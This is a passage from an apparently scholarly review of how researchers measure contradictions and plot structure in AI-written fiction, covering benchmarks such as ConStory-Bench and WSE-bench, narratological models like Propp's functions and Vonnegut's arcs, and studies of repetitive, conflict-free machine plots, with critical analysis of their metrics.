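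The comparison for summaries is also skewed by length, because the detector raises more false alarms on long stories and most of the full fairy tales are much longer than their summaries. A fairer baseline for a 1,000-word summary would be closer to 14% than to 31%, which would make the summaries look worse.

Both comparisons are between human originals and machine adaptations. A person who cut a fairy tale to 1,000 words might also leave out the scene in which the dragon wakes up. The results are good evidence that these models damaged plots when adapting them, but don't show that people would have done better. To test that, researchers would need to have people shorten and modernize the same tales, then run the same detector on their versions.

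## Counting contradictions in long machine-written stories

Most stories in FlawedFictions take a few minutes to read, and a checker only has to find one planted error. A 10,000-word story that a model writes from scratch can contain many contradictions, so a yes-or-no verdict isn't very informative. ConStory-Bench, the benchmark in *Lost in Stories*, counts the contradictions instead.

The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn stories from seven public collections into 2,000 writing prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One is for a story about a dog who has to give up table scraps because of chronic pancreatitis. In another, the model has to expand an anecdote about a pizza-shop manager in Alaska who runs into a moose on a delivery. Some prompts supply an opening to continue, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

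The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, works in four stages:

1. It searches the story for passages that may conflict, using separate instructions for each of five categories of error.
2. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, where they occur, the type of error and its reasoning.
4. It puts the results into a standard format for counting.

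### Nineteen kinds of error

The five categories contain 19 kinds of error:

| Category | Kinds of error | Nearest narrative concept |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | Time and cause in the fabula |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities | Knowledge states, and what the story has established about a character |
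| World-building and setting | Core rules, social norms, geography | Rules of the story world |
| Factual and detail consistency | Appearance, names, quantities | Facts of the story world |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style | Narration and focalization, for perspective only |

The paper describes this scheme as grounded in narrative theory, citing two studies of how well models write stories: Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) and Ismayilzada and colleagues (2024). The matches in the last column don't come from the paper.

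Narratologists and philosophers have analysed knowledge errors and broken world rules in detail, so these categories match existing theory closely. Other categories share little more than a name with a theoretical concept. For example, a journey that takes three days in one chapter and a week in another is a duration error, but this isn't what Genette meant by duration. Changes in eye colour have no special theory and don't need one, because they plainly fit the definition of a continuity error.

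Several of the other kinds of error, such as an abandoned clue or a change of tone, don't contradict anything. The checker's instructions illustrate a change of tone with a man slipping on a banana peel at a solemn funeral, a stock scene of black comedy. They also treat a shift from omniscient to limited narration as an error, although Genette thought that each text sets its own norm for focalization.

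The scheme mostly covers the fabula and has little to do with discourse. It also has no obvious place for puzzling motives like those of the wolf in "Little Red Riding Hood".

### Errors per word and words per error

The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

The researchers calculate this for each story and average it over all of a model's stories. They also compare models that answered the same prompt, by giving each story the score

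words ÷ (1 + errors)

and ranking the models by it. A model's final rank is its average over all prompts, so a low number is good. Here is how both measures treat three imaginary stories:

| Story | Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words | Words ÷ (1 + errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 1 | 4 | 1,250 |
| B | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 3,333 |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

B is ahead of A on both measures, but the ranking also puts B ahead of C, which has no errors. B would tie with C if it had a third error and fall behind with a fourth. Longer stories score higher even when the error rate is the same. At two errors per 10,000 words, a 5,000-word story scores 2,500 and a 20,000-word story scores 4,000.

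Rewarding length makes sense here, since a model that stops after 1,000 words hasn't done what the prompt asked. But the formula keeps rewarding length beyond 10,000 words, where the extra text also departs from the prompt.

The effect is large in the published results:

| Model or system | Errors per 10,000 words | Average rank | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 3.05 | 9,050 |
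| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 7.79 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 4.90 | 8,929 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 5.45 | 13,393 |
| Grok-4 | 0.670 | 13.38 | 2,765 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 6.94 | 8,399 |

LongWriter-Zero, a model trained for long outputs, has the same error rate as Grok-4 but ranks far higher. DOME, which writes from an outline and keeps a record of facts, ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro even though DOME's error rate is more than three times as high.

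The paper reports a few of these numbers inconsistently. Its text gives ranks of 2.80 for GPT-5 and 4.54 for Claude. A second table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with a rate of 0.302 and an average of 5,091 words, and assigns the 0.305 to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 comes first in every version.

The paper is also inconsistent about how it calculates error rates. A worked example in the appendix divides total errors by total words, which gives 1.83 for its five stories, instead of averaging over stories, which gives 1.43. The published results seem to mix the two methods. Claude's overall rate is 0.520, but its rates for the five categories add up to 0.416, about what its average of 0.37 errors in 8,929 words would give. Averaging over stories gives great weight to errors in short ones, since a single error in 1,000 words counts as a rate of 10.

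The word "errors" may also be misleading because, according to Wan and Chen, the released code counts how many of the 19 kinds of error occur in a story. If three characters' eyes change colour, the code counts one error.

### What goes wrong, and where

GPT-5's rate amounts to about one reported error in every eleven stories, or roughly one per 100,000 words. Most errors in nearly every model involve factual details and timelines, including about 85% of Claude's and nearly 90% of GPT-5's. Most models also had a higher error rate when they started from a minimal premise than when they continued an existing opening (0.670 versus 0.387 for Claude).

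Error counts grew roughly in proportion to story length, though the relationship was weaker for some models. The correlation was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.478 for Claude.

The paper reports that most contradictions occur between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but its average positions for each type are mostly earlier. They range from 12% for confusions of perspective to 49% for dates, and only dates and quantities are above 40%. The two halves of a contradiction are on average 31% of the story apart for geography but only 5% for perspective, which suggests that perspective slips usually contradict something nearby.

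If the two passages in each contradiction fell at random points in a story, the later one would come about two-thirds of the way through on average. In these stories it comes at about the midpoint or earlier, even allowing for pairs the checker recorded in reverse order. Models may make more of their mistakes early, but a checker that examined later chapters less thoroughly would produce the same pattern.

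The paper also looks for signs of error in the models' probabilities. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. For two Qwen models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text. The paper concludes that a model "does not err unknowingly" and suggests running a check whenever entropy is high.

The comparison doesn't support that much, because contradictions usually involve names, numbers and colours, which are hard to predict even when they're right. When a story first mentions Ana's eyes, brown and green may be equally likely, and neither would be a mistake. A better baseline would be correct passages that state the same kinds of detail.

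Different categories of error are only weakly correlated. The strongest correlation across all models, between errors in factual details and errors in characterization, is 0.304, so one explains about 9% of the variation in the other. Story length could account for some of this correlation, because longer stories have more room for errors of every kind.

### How far to trust the checker

To test the checker, the researchers had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking generate 200 stories with five planted errors each, one per category. The checker reported 622 errors and found 550 of the 1,000 planted ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 0.884, and its recall, the share of planted errors it found, was 0.550. Recall was lowest for narrative and style errors, at 0.350.

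These stories had five errors each and, as with the FlawedFictions detector, precision would be lower where errors are rarer. Multiplying the published rates by 0.884 ÷ 0.550, or about 1.6, would therefore probably overcorrect them. It would raise GPT-5's rate from 0.11 to 0.18.

The 72 wrong reports come to 0.36 per story, which is nearly as many as the checker made in total for Claude's ordinary stories (0.37) and four times as many as for GPT-5's (0.09). Some of the 72 may correctly identify errors that nobody planted. In the main test, the checker made 0.27 reports per ordinary story by the same Qwen model, so about 54 of the 72 might have appeared without any planting. Nobody has established how many of the reports on ordinary stories are right.

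The paper illustrates the checker's ability to find subtle contradictions with five reports, which aren't reassuring. One is clearly right, since Dorian's blue eyes turn emerald. In another, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker interpreted the first statement as a claim to ten years of hitchhiking, but it only means that he started around 1990, so the two statements agree if the conversation takes place in 1996. In a third, the checker reports a shift of perspective because a first-person narrator also describes a trembling cabin, which first-person narrators can do.

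Two professional web-novel writers also searched for the planted errors. They found 171 (17.1%) according to the paper's text, but an average of 138.5 (13.9%) according to its table. Both figures are far below the checker's.

The writers had little chance to do better. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were as long as the same model's stories in the main test, each writer had more than a million words to read. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 72 hours, so either these stories were much shorter or the writers skimmed. The English majors did much better on FlawedFictions, where the stories were short and had only one planted error each.

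### Do errors matter if readers miss them?

The writers did best on characterization, where they found 24% of the planted errors, and worst on factual details, where they found 7%. Yet factual details make up more than half of Claude's reported errors and nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's. The benchmark's scores therefore depend heavily on errors that hurried readers seldom notice.

If contradictions are bad because they spoil stories for readers, an error that nobody notices does no harm. Conan Doyle put Watson's wound in different places in different stories, and in more than a century few readers have given up on him because of it. But a popular story has many readers, and one who spots an error can point it out to the rest. Readers of a detective story may even look for errors, since a wrong train time could break an alibi.

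A plain count of contradictions gives an error about Dorian's eyes the same weight as a murderer who was in another city during the killing. To find suitable weights, researchers could give one group of readers a story with a particular error and another group the corrected version, then compare how much each group liked it. The errors that reduce ratings would deserve the most weight, whether or not readers could say what was wrong.

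### Contradictions on purpose

The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't separate mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending. The problem also affects ordinary scenes. One of their examples of an error is Sarah, a shy student who suddenly stands up and tells the class how amazing she is. The next sentence says that her classmates were completely surprised, so the contradiction is probably deliberate.

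Another example looks like a flashback. A narrator plays music beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house, then begins a passage with "It happened on a night when the opera house was alive". The checker marks this as a contradiction because the building can't be both ruined and full of life, but the passage could describe a night before the building fell into ruin.

False alarms like these may affect some models more than others. A model that writes more flashbacks, liars and sudden changes of heart will trigger more of them than one that tells simple stories in order. Its measured error rate could then be higher even if it makes fewer real mistakes.

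### Newer models and another judge

Wan and Chen reran the benchmark in September 2026 with 100 of its prompts, newer models and a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In stories of about 10,000 words written in one go, the judge found 5.4 kinds of error per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rates are 8.0 and 9.3 if every contradiction is counted separately.

By the same formula, GPT-5.6 Luna's 5.4 is nearly fifty times GPT-5's 0.113. It would be very surprising if the newer model contradicted itself that much more often, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge and its instructions.

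The same judge can report far more contradictions under different instructions. Wan and Chen told their judge to report only contradictions that appear after a marker in the text. They tested 20 stories with no marker, which made the instruction impossible to follow, and with every chapter marked. The markers nearly tripled the number of reports, and people who checked the reports confirmed about the same share. Error rates are therefore comparable only when the judge and its instructions are the same.

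Wan and Chen used the markers to help correct the under-reporting of contradictions in very long stories. In stories from an earlier version of their writing system, the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions at 100,000 words as at 20,000. The judge now uses the whole story as evidence but reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

They used this method to compare two ways of writing a story chapter by chapter. In one, the model rewrites a summary after each chapter. In the other, it updates a structured record of the characters, past events and setups that still need to be resolved, such as a planted clue, and can also search earlier chapters.

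For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods had about the same rate of contradictions at 10,000 words. At 100,000 words, the judge reported 9.4 contradictions per 10,000 words with the summary and 7.2 with the record. The gap was wider for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 11.8 for the summary and 7.2 for the record. *ConWriter* (2026) reports a similar benefit on ConStory-Bench, for models from three families, from tracking a story's state and repairing errors locally.

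### Consistency and richness

A model can avoid contradictions by writing a story in which hardly anything happens. ConStory-Bench wouldn't penalize this, because its score rewards length but not the number of events. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistency and development separately.

In the benchmark WSE-bench, a model runs an interactive story for up to 20 steps. At each step, a simulated player picks one of three actions according to a fixed random schedule, and the model narrates what follows. The 42 starting situations, each with five characters, come from a game set in the Chinese city of Bianjing in 1100, from a simulated society called Smallville, and from the openings of seven plays, including *Hamlet* and *A Doll's House*.

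Three model judges look for the first step that contradicts the story so far. A step counts as a contradiction only if:

- the starting situation or an earlier step established a fact
- the new step establishes something that conflicts with it
- the new step doesn't state or clearly imply a change that reconciles the two

The last condition prevents many false alarms, since a character may leave the room or change her mind. But a twist that the story explains two steps later would still count as a contradiction.

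The consistency score is the average, over the 20 steps, of the estimated share of stories that are still free of contradictions. Nothing in a story after its first contradiction affects the score. Some stories stop early because of a technical failure, and the estimate leaves them out from then on. Suppose a model writes ten stories and one contradicts itself at step 5. The share falls to 9/10. Two others then stop early, and at step 12 one of the remaining seven contradicts itself, so the share falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or about 0.77. The average is (4 × 1 + 7 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.77) ÷ 20, which gives a score of about 86 out of 100.

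Richness combines how often something meaningful happens with how varied the developments are:

richness = 100 × √(Q × B)

Q rises logarithmically with the number of new developments per step, reaching its maximum of 1 at 3.5 developments. B is the average of the judges' ratings for events, characters and relationships, and the wider world, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One development per step gives a Q of 0.46, which combined with a B of 0.58 gives a richness of about 52. Because Q and B are multiplied, a story full of similar fights can't get a top richness score. A development that contradicts the story still adds to richness, because contradictions lower only the consistency score.

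The judges' majority verdict on consistency agreed with people's in 85.7% of cases in a sample of 120 stories. For richness, the correlation with human scores was 0.861 on 36 stories.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models. GPT-5.6-sol was the most consistent, with an average of 99.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest richness, at 68.0, but lower consistency. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the three judges. The judges weren't told which model had written each story, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro could still have scored writing like its own higher.

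The best evidence of a trade-off between richness and consistency comes from running the same model in different ways. In the simplest version, one copy of the model decides what everyone does and narrates it. In another, a separate copy proposes an action for each of the four characters the player doesn't control. For the six strongest models, using separate copies raised richness by 14.6 points and lowered consistency by 2.7. Adding a step that plans the events before the narration raised richness by 3.4 points and lowered consistency by 5.3.

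Chen and colleagues say that the two qualities don't form a smooth trade-off. Of the 144 combinations of model and setup, six were undominated, meaning that no other combination did at least as well on both scores and better on one. Only two of the six could rank first on some weighted average of the two scores.

For example, suppose one setup scores 80 for consistency and 80 for richness, a second scores 90 and 60, and a third scores 100 and 50. No weighted average of the two scores ranks the second setup first, yet it is the best choice for someone who wants the richest story with a consistency of at least 85. This is a good reason to report the scores separately. The exact shape of the trade-off is less certain, because there were only 42 stories for each combination and the best result among the 144 combinations will be partly due to luck.

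Part of the trade-off may also arise because a story in which more happens establishes more facts that later text can contradict. If a model produces twice as many developments and contradicts itself slightly sooner, it may be tracking the story's facts better than before. The number of contradictions per development would show whether it is, but WSE-bench stops at the first contradiction and doesn't report that rate.

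Unlike Wan and Chen's record, the structured memory in WSE-bench didn't improve consistency. For the strongest models, the change was 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The likely reason, as with the memory system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, is that the model already had the full story so far. Wan and Chen's system doesn't supply the full story automatically. The memory step in WSE-bench also failed often, which cut many stories short.

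For the strongest models, 56% of first contradictions came after step 10, so a test half as long would have missed most of them. Stories that began from famous plays were no less consistent than the others, although Chen and colleagues had expected the models' knowledge of the original plots to cause problems.

Where at least two judges agreed on the type, conflicts about time were the most common, at 31% of the strongest models' first contradictions. Only 4 of 464 were about what a character knew. Models may rarely make that mistake, but the count could also be low because model judges are poor at noticing it, as they were when the Duke used Beatrice's private phrase.

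## Plot shape: functions, arcs and turning points

A story can be free of contradictions and still have a badly built plot, with its worst crisis on the first page or no crisis at all. Critics and scholars have proposed several models of overall plot structure, and researchers have turned some of them into measurements.

### Five models of a whole plot

Propp's functions are types of event, defined by their role in the plot. A dragon that kidnaps a princess and a witch who steals a baby both supply "villainy". Propp studied about 100 Russian folktales and found that a tale may omit functions, but that those it includes come in a fixed order. He gave each function a symbol so that he could write a whole tale as a formula. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, reproduce one:

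β³ δ¹ A¹ B¹ C ↑ H¹–I¹ K⁴ ↓ w°

A tsar's three daughters go for a walk (β) and stay too long in the garden (δ). A dragon kidnaps them (A), and a call for help goes out (B). Three heroes set off (C ↑), fight the dragon and win (H–I), free the daughters (K), return (↓) and collect a reward (w). The raised numbers mark variants of a function.

The nineteenth-century German writer Gustav Freytag divided a drama into what people now usually call exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and dénouement. He drew these parts as a pyramid with the climax at the top, so it comes near the middle of a play.

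Todorov argued in 1971 that a narrative moves from one equilibrium to another through a disruption, the recognition that something is wrong and an attempt to put it right. One of his examples is a Russian tale in which birds carry off a baby while his sister is out playing. She finds him gone, goes after him and brings him home.

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut drew stories as curves, with time on the horizontal axis and the protagonist's fortune on the vertical axis. Researchers often use seven of these arcs: rags to riches (rise), riches to rags (fall), man in a hole (fall, rise), Icarus (rise, fall), Cinderella (rise, fall, rise), Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) and double man in a hole (fall, rise, fall, rise).

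In 2019, Pinelopi Papalampidi and colleagues defined five turning points for analysing films:

- **Opportunity:** an early event sets the stage.
- **Change of plans:** the main goal emerges or changes.
- **Point of no return:** the protagonists commit themselves to it.
- **Major setback:** they fail or run into serious trouble.
- **Climax:** the action peaks and the central conflict is resolved.

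Here is how each model might describe Ana's three sentences:

| Model | What it records | Ana's story |
|---|---|---|
| Propp | Types of event, in order | Departure, harm, return |
| Freytag | The build-up and release of dramatic action | Rising action that stops before a climax |
| Todorov | The passage from one stable state to another | Equilibrium, disruption, the start of recognition |
| Vonnegut | The protagonist's fortune over time | A fall |
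| Papalampidi | The positions of five key events | Perhaps a major setback on Tuesday, but no climax |

Propp's model specifies events in the most detail, so it fits only one kind of tale. Vonnegut's specifies them in the least detail, so a story about a lost letter and a story about a lost war can have the same curve. The curve also depends on what counts as fortune. Ana's curve falls on Tuesday if fortune means her circumstances, but it may not fall until Friday if fortune means her happiness.

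The position of a turning point depends on how the story is told as well as what happens, because researchers measure it in the text. Opening Ana's story on Friday, for example, would move the fire to a later position. The word "climax" can also cause confusion, because a climax halfway through is normal for Freytag but early for the films Papalampidi studied.

### Story grammars and the slide projector

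In the 1970s, psychologists and computer scientists tried to write the grammar of stories that the French structuralists had hoped for. A story grammar is a set of rules for dividing a story into parts and those parts into smaller ones. A very simple one might have two rules:

- story = setting + episode
- episode = problem + goal + attempt + outcome

John Black and Robert Wilensky objected in 1979 that such grammars leave out some stories and accept some texts that aren't stories. They argued, for example, that the grammars would accept a mere procedure. Suppose a lecture is about to start and the screen is blank. Kim wants to show her slides, so she plugs in the projector, and it comes on. This has every part the two rules require, but few people would call it much of a story. The grammars would also accept TALE-SPIN's dull story about the hungry bear.

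The objection about coverage was partly technical. Many of the grammars were context-free, which means that each part has to be an unbroken stretch of the story. They couldn't describe an episode that breaks off for a subplot and resumes later.

Defenders replied that the critics hadn't shown that such interruptions occur in the simple tales the grammars were designed for. They also said there was no adequate evidence that the grammars accept procedures. *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981) adds that Black and Wilensky misapplied formal language theory and relied on doubtful analogies with English grammar.

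The reply about interruptions is reasonable for folktales, but it means that story grammars don't cover most modern novels. The reply about procedures looks weaker because of an experiment on memory for everyday actions. Psychologists showed people videotapes of an actor doing things like setting up a slide projector. Viewers were better at remembering actions that served a goal than actions that didn't. If an action came out of its usual order, they tended to remember it in its usual place. Researchers had found the same patterns in memory for stories and taken them as support for story grammars. The patterns may instead come from what people know about plans, even outside stories.

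A grammar also has slots for goals and attempts, while in most stories these come from characters who get in each other's way. Wilensky (1983), in *Story grammars versus story points*, proposed a theory based on a story's points, roughly what makes it worth telling. Points are closer to what someone judging fiction wants to know, but it is much harder to write rules for them.

### GPT-4's film plots

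Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the arcs and turning points of human and machine plots in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out well-known ones that a model might have memorized. They reworded each film's title and opening sentences, gave them to GPT-4 along with the genre, and had it write its own synopsis. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis then labelled 440 synopses, with three people on each. The synopses averaged about 700 words.

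The first three turning points came at about the same places in both groups, but GPT-4's major setbacks and climaxes came earlier. In the horror film *The Dark and the Wicked*, for example, a brother and sister return to the family farm, where their father is dying and a demon is driving people to kill themselves. The major setback comes in sentence 25 of 32, when the brother abandons his sister, and the climax follows three sentences later.

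In GPT-4's story, the siblings also go home to a dying father, and they discover that their family is cursed because its ancestors stole land from Native Americans. The setback comes in sentence 17 of 31. The climax comes in sentence 22, when the siblings have made amends and their father begins to breathe more easily. The last nine sentences are peaceful, with laughter, grateful neighbours and a beautiful sunset.

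Happy endings like this were typical. More than half of GPT-4's plots were of the man-in-a-hole type, which was also the most common type in the films. Riches to rags made up 14.6% of the human plots but 1.3% of GPT-4's, and Oedipus made up 9.3% of the human plots but 1.7% of GPT-4's. Rags to riches was more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0% compared with 4.4%.

These gaps are large, but they were measured in synopses, not full stories. A synopsis compresses some scenes more than others, so an event three-quarters of the way through it may come elsewhere in the film. The human synopses also summarize finished films by professional teams, while GPT-4 invented its plots as it summarized them. A fairer comparison would ask people to write synopses from the same openings and genres, and some of them might also choose happy endings.

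When asked for a specific arc, GPT-4 produced it 54% of the time on average, ranging from 71% for man in a hole to 33% for Cinderella and riches to rags. It did better on Icarus (67%) and Oedipus (64%), which both end badly, than on rags to riches (57%), although Tian and colleagues conclude that it struggles with plots that go badly. The lack of unhappy endings therefore seems to be at least partly a default rather than a limit on what GPT-4 can write.

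Annotators judged sets of stories with assigned arcs more varied than sets from plain outlines in 68% of comparisons and less varied in 23%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 22 comparisons.

### Finding the turning points

Tian and colleagues also tested whether five models could find the turning points in a synopsis. The main score counts only the exact sentence that the annotators chose. A second score accepts any sentence within three of it. Here are the averages over the five turning points:

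| Reader | Exact sentence | Within three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 31.3% | 72.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 | 25.3% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 20.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.8% | 60.5% |

The best model was 15 points behind people at finding the exact sentence and 5 points behind at finding the general area. It did slightly better than people at finding the area of the opportunity and the climax. Some of its accuracy on areas may come from learning where such events usually occur. Seven sentences are nearly a fifth of an average synopsis, so a program that always guessed the usual position would be a useful baseline.

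When people marked turning points, they chose the same sentence as the answer key less than half the time. Tian and colleagues nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.90 between annotators. If they calculated it over all five turning points, it would be high almost automatically, since the opportunity nearly always comes first and the climax last. For arcs, agreement corrected for chance was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Readers can disagree about whether a setback is a minor obstacle or a fall, which can change whether they label a story rags-to-riches or Cinderella.

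People disagree about which sentence matters most even in very short stories. Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026), in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, asked people to pick the most important sentence in each of 500 five-sentence stories. In one, Bob's tennis serve hits Ricky on the head, Ricky faints, and Bob gives him water. The serve is a fairly clear choice, but on average people's answers were as spread out as if each story had two equally good candidates.

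The same study tested newer models on the film summaries in which Papalampidi and colleagues had labelled turning points. The models rated how likely someone retelling the story would be to include each sentence. The score is roughly the share of nearby sentences that a model rated below the turning point, so guessing gets 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.76, the same as the older GPT-4.1. This tests the ability to find turning points only indirectly, because the models weren't asked to identify them and a retelling might include a memorable detail that doesn't change the plot.

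Sterner and colleagues also compared several theories of what makes an event important, using a small model that represents texts as lists of numbers. Roland Barthes thought the main events are those whose removal changes a story most, which is close to the test behind causal networks. He also thought they make the best summary. William Labov and Joshua Waletzky thought the main events are the hardest to move elsewhere in the story. Todorov's idea of disruption suggests looking for the sentence that most changes the story so far. The summary test, which measures similarity to the whole story, predicted turning points best, at 0.66, and the disruption test did worst, at 0.54. This is weak evidence against Todorov, because a change in a list of numbers is a crude measure of a broken equilibrium.

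Identifying Propp's functions requires finer distinctions. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted the functions to Chinese web fiction after studying 100 popular novels. Their list has 34 functions, 15 of them new or revised. They include memory loss, an explanation of the world's system of powers, and the "golden finger", a special ability or object that gives the hero an advantage. The researchers then asked ten models to identify the functions in two short passages. The best, Qwen3-32B and Doubao, had an accuracy of 0.364, which corresponds to 4 of the 11 labels.

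Two passages are far too few to show that the models don't understand narrative functions. The answer key is also debatable. At one point a man appears carrying a torch and wearing a mask that hides his face. The key labels this "exposure", which the list defines as the unmasking of an enemy or a deception. A model that chose another label may have read the passage correctly.

### One plot for 236 countries

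One of the annotators in the film study complained that GPT-4's characters never faced real risk and that they settled conflicts by "talking it out" or through "community effort". Rettberg and Wigers found the same pattern in a much larger set of stories. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and its equivalents for the other countries.

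In the typical story, someone lives in or returns to a small town that is losing its traditions, organizes a festival or similar event, and revives the community. The American stories have trains, and 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train". The Norwegian ones have forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are called "The Whispering Pines". Norway's best-known folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins the princess and half the kingdom.

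Of the 11,800 stories, Rettberg and Wigers closely read only those for four nationalities and sampled many others. They used one small model and essentially one prompt, and they acknowledge that the prompt may have caused some of the similarity. A request for a national story tends to invite themes of heritage. Human writers can be just as repetitive in some genres. Rettberg and Wigers cite a count of 424 Hallmark films in which 40% of the protagonists return to their home town.

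Relationships between characters show a similar lack of trouble. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) started with over 1,200 science-fiction stories, most by four models from 2024 and the rest from Project Gutenberg. Their program linked two characters if they appeared in the same short passage, and marked the link positive or negative according to the mood of the passages they shared.

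They then measured density, the share of possible pairs that have a link. For *n* characters and *m* links it is:

density = 2*m* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

The human stories averaged 0.18 and the models' stories between 0.34 and 0.47. About 47% of the links in the human stories were positive, compared with 62% to 83% in the models' stories. But the program measures the mood of a passage, so it may count two friends in a shipwreck as enemies. The human stories are also decades older, and larger casts tend to produce sparser networks. The result fits the findings on arcs, but these problems make it weaker evidence than the number of stories suggests.

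A model can also repeat itself when it continues a single opening. Ma and colleagues had three models continue their test passages five times each. Doubao's five continuations used only two sequences of functions, which differed only in whether the hero lost his memory or got into a fight. Ma and colleagues attribute the repetition to the models' poor understanding of plot, as do Tian and colleagues, but neither study shows that poor understanding causes it. Ma and colleagues also didn't have people continue the same passages for comparison. The web novels have formulas of their own, such as battle scenes that run from an opening situation through a fight to victory or defeat.

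Researchers have since used turning points to measure this kind of variety automatically. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) use the same formula. It expresses the position of each turning point as a fraction of the story's length, *r*, and averages the five differences between two stories:

distance = (|*r*₁ − *r*₁′| + … + |*r*₅ − *r*₅′|) ÷ 5

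The diversity score is the average distance between stories across all pairs, and it measures only variety in pacing. The two versions of *The Dark and the Wicked* are only about 0.12 apart, though one ends in slaughter and the other at sunset. A hundred stories about village festivals could get a high score if their climaxes came at different points.

### Whose plots do the models fit?

All five models come from Europe or North America, and some fit stories from other regions better than others. Todorov's stages fit the Javanese Panji tales on the surface, but critics say the stages miss the movement from physical to spiritual reality. Propp's list needed 15 changes before it suited Chinese web fiction. Arcs require less of a story, but they still need a protagonist whose changing fortune is the main thing to follow, and a story about a whole village over a century might not have one.

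Language models can impose a Western pattern too. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a 2026 study in which ChatGPT and Gemini repeatedly wrote stories about noncitizens as hero's journeys, following Joseph Campbell's cycle of departure, initiation and return. The stories favoured economic success and cheerful feelings, and gave little space to trauma or irregular migration status. An evaluator who rewarded a complete hero's journey would give these stories high marks for the plot pattern that makes them misleading.

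### Shape and quality

Tian and colleagues tested whether planning the turning points improves a story. A model wrote stories from three kinds of outline. The first was a plain outline. In the second, the model marked its own point of no return, major setback and climax, which the prompt defined. The third replaced the model's setback and climax with human-written ones. Annotators ranked the results, and the table shows how often each kind came first:

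| Outline | Suspense | Emotional effect | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.9% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| Model's own turning points | 48.3% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| Human turning points | 46.1% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

Both kinds of turning points helped a great deal. It isn't clear how much the structure contributed, because the prompts with turning points also included an instruction to make something go badly wrong. Adding only that instruction to the plain prompt would separate the two explanations. The human events were no better overall than the model's own, and Tian and colleagues noticed that they sometimes made the plot illogical, so a good setback also has to fit the story.

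A story can also have all the parts and still be nonsense. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) turns Todorov's stages into a score for narrativity. A text without a disruption gets 1. Any other text gets one more than the number of different stages in it, up to a maximum of 5, so Ana's story gets 4. Three annotators applied the scheme to 200 very short stories and agreed only moderately, often because they differed over whether a story began in equilibrium or was already disrupted.

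The models had to write a new ending for a story after a change to one event. In one story, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and in the changed version her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. A Llama model trained on human endings wrote that the passengers were looking forward to the museums and that Kimmy was very excited. This copies the original ending, which keeps the story's stages but ignores the crash.

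Another version of Llama was trained with the stage score as its reward. A reader who didn't know which version had written which story compared 50 pairs of stories and preferred this version's 72% of the time. Yet its stories had a lower average stage score in that comparison, 4.58 against 4.82. Training on the score seems to have helped, but ranking the two versions by their average scores would have put the less preferred one first. The reader was one of the paper's authors, so the result needs repeating with outside readers.

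Plot patterns can also be so broad that they fit almost any story. In *Structural Patterns in Award-Winning Novellas*, Kaplan, Shmilovici and Last (2026) took patterns for comedy, mystery, romance, satire and tragedy from a story-writing system called PatternTeller. The tragedy pattern runs from normal life through a crisis and a downfall to a final act. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored each of 35 novellas from 0 to 2 on every stage of every pattern, and a pattern counted as a strong match for a novella if its total score was high enough.

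The model rated the average novella a strong match for 2.83 of the five genres, while the human expert, who used general knowledge of the genres, chose an average of 1.37. It gave *Lord of the Flies*, in which stranded schoolboys start killing each other, top marks as a comedy, partly because of Piggy's pedantic complaints. The model and the expert shared at least one of their top two genres for 25 of the 35 novellas. Chance would give 24.5, because two random pairs out of five genres overlap 70% of the time.

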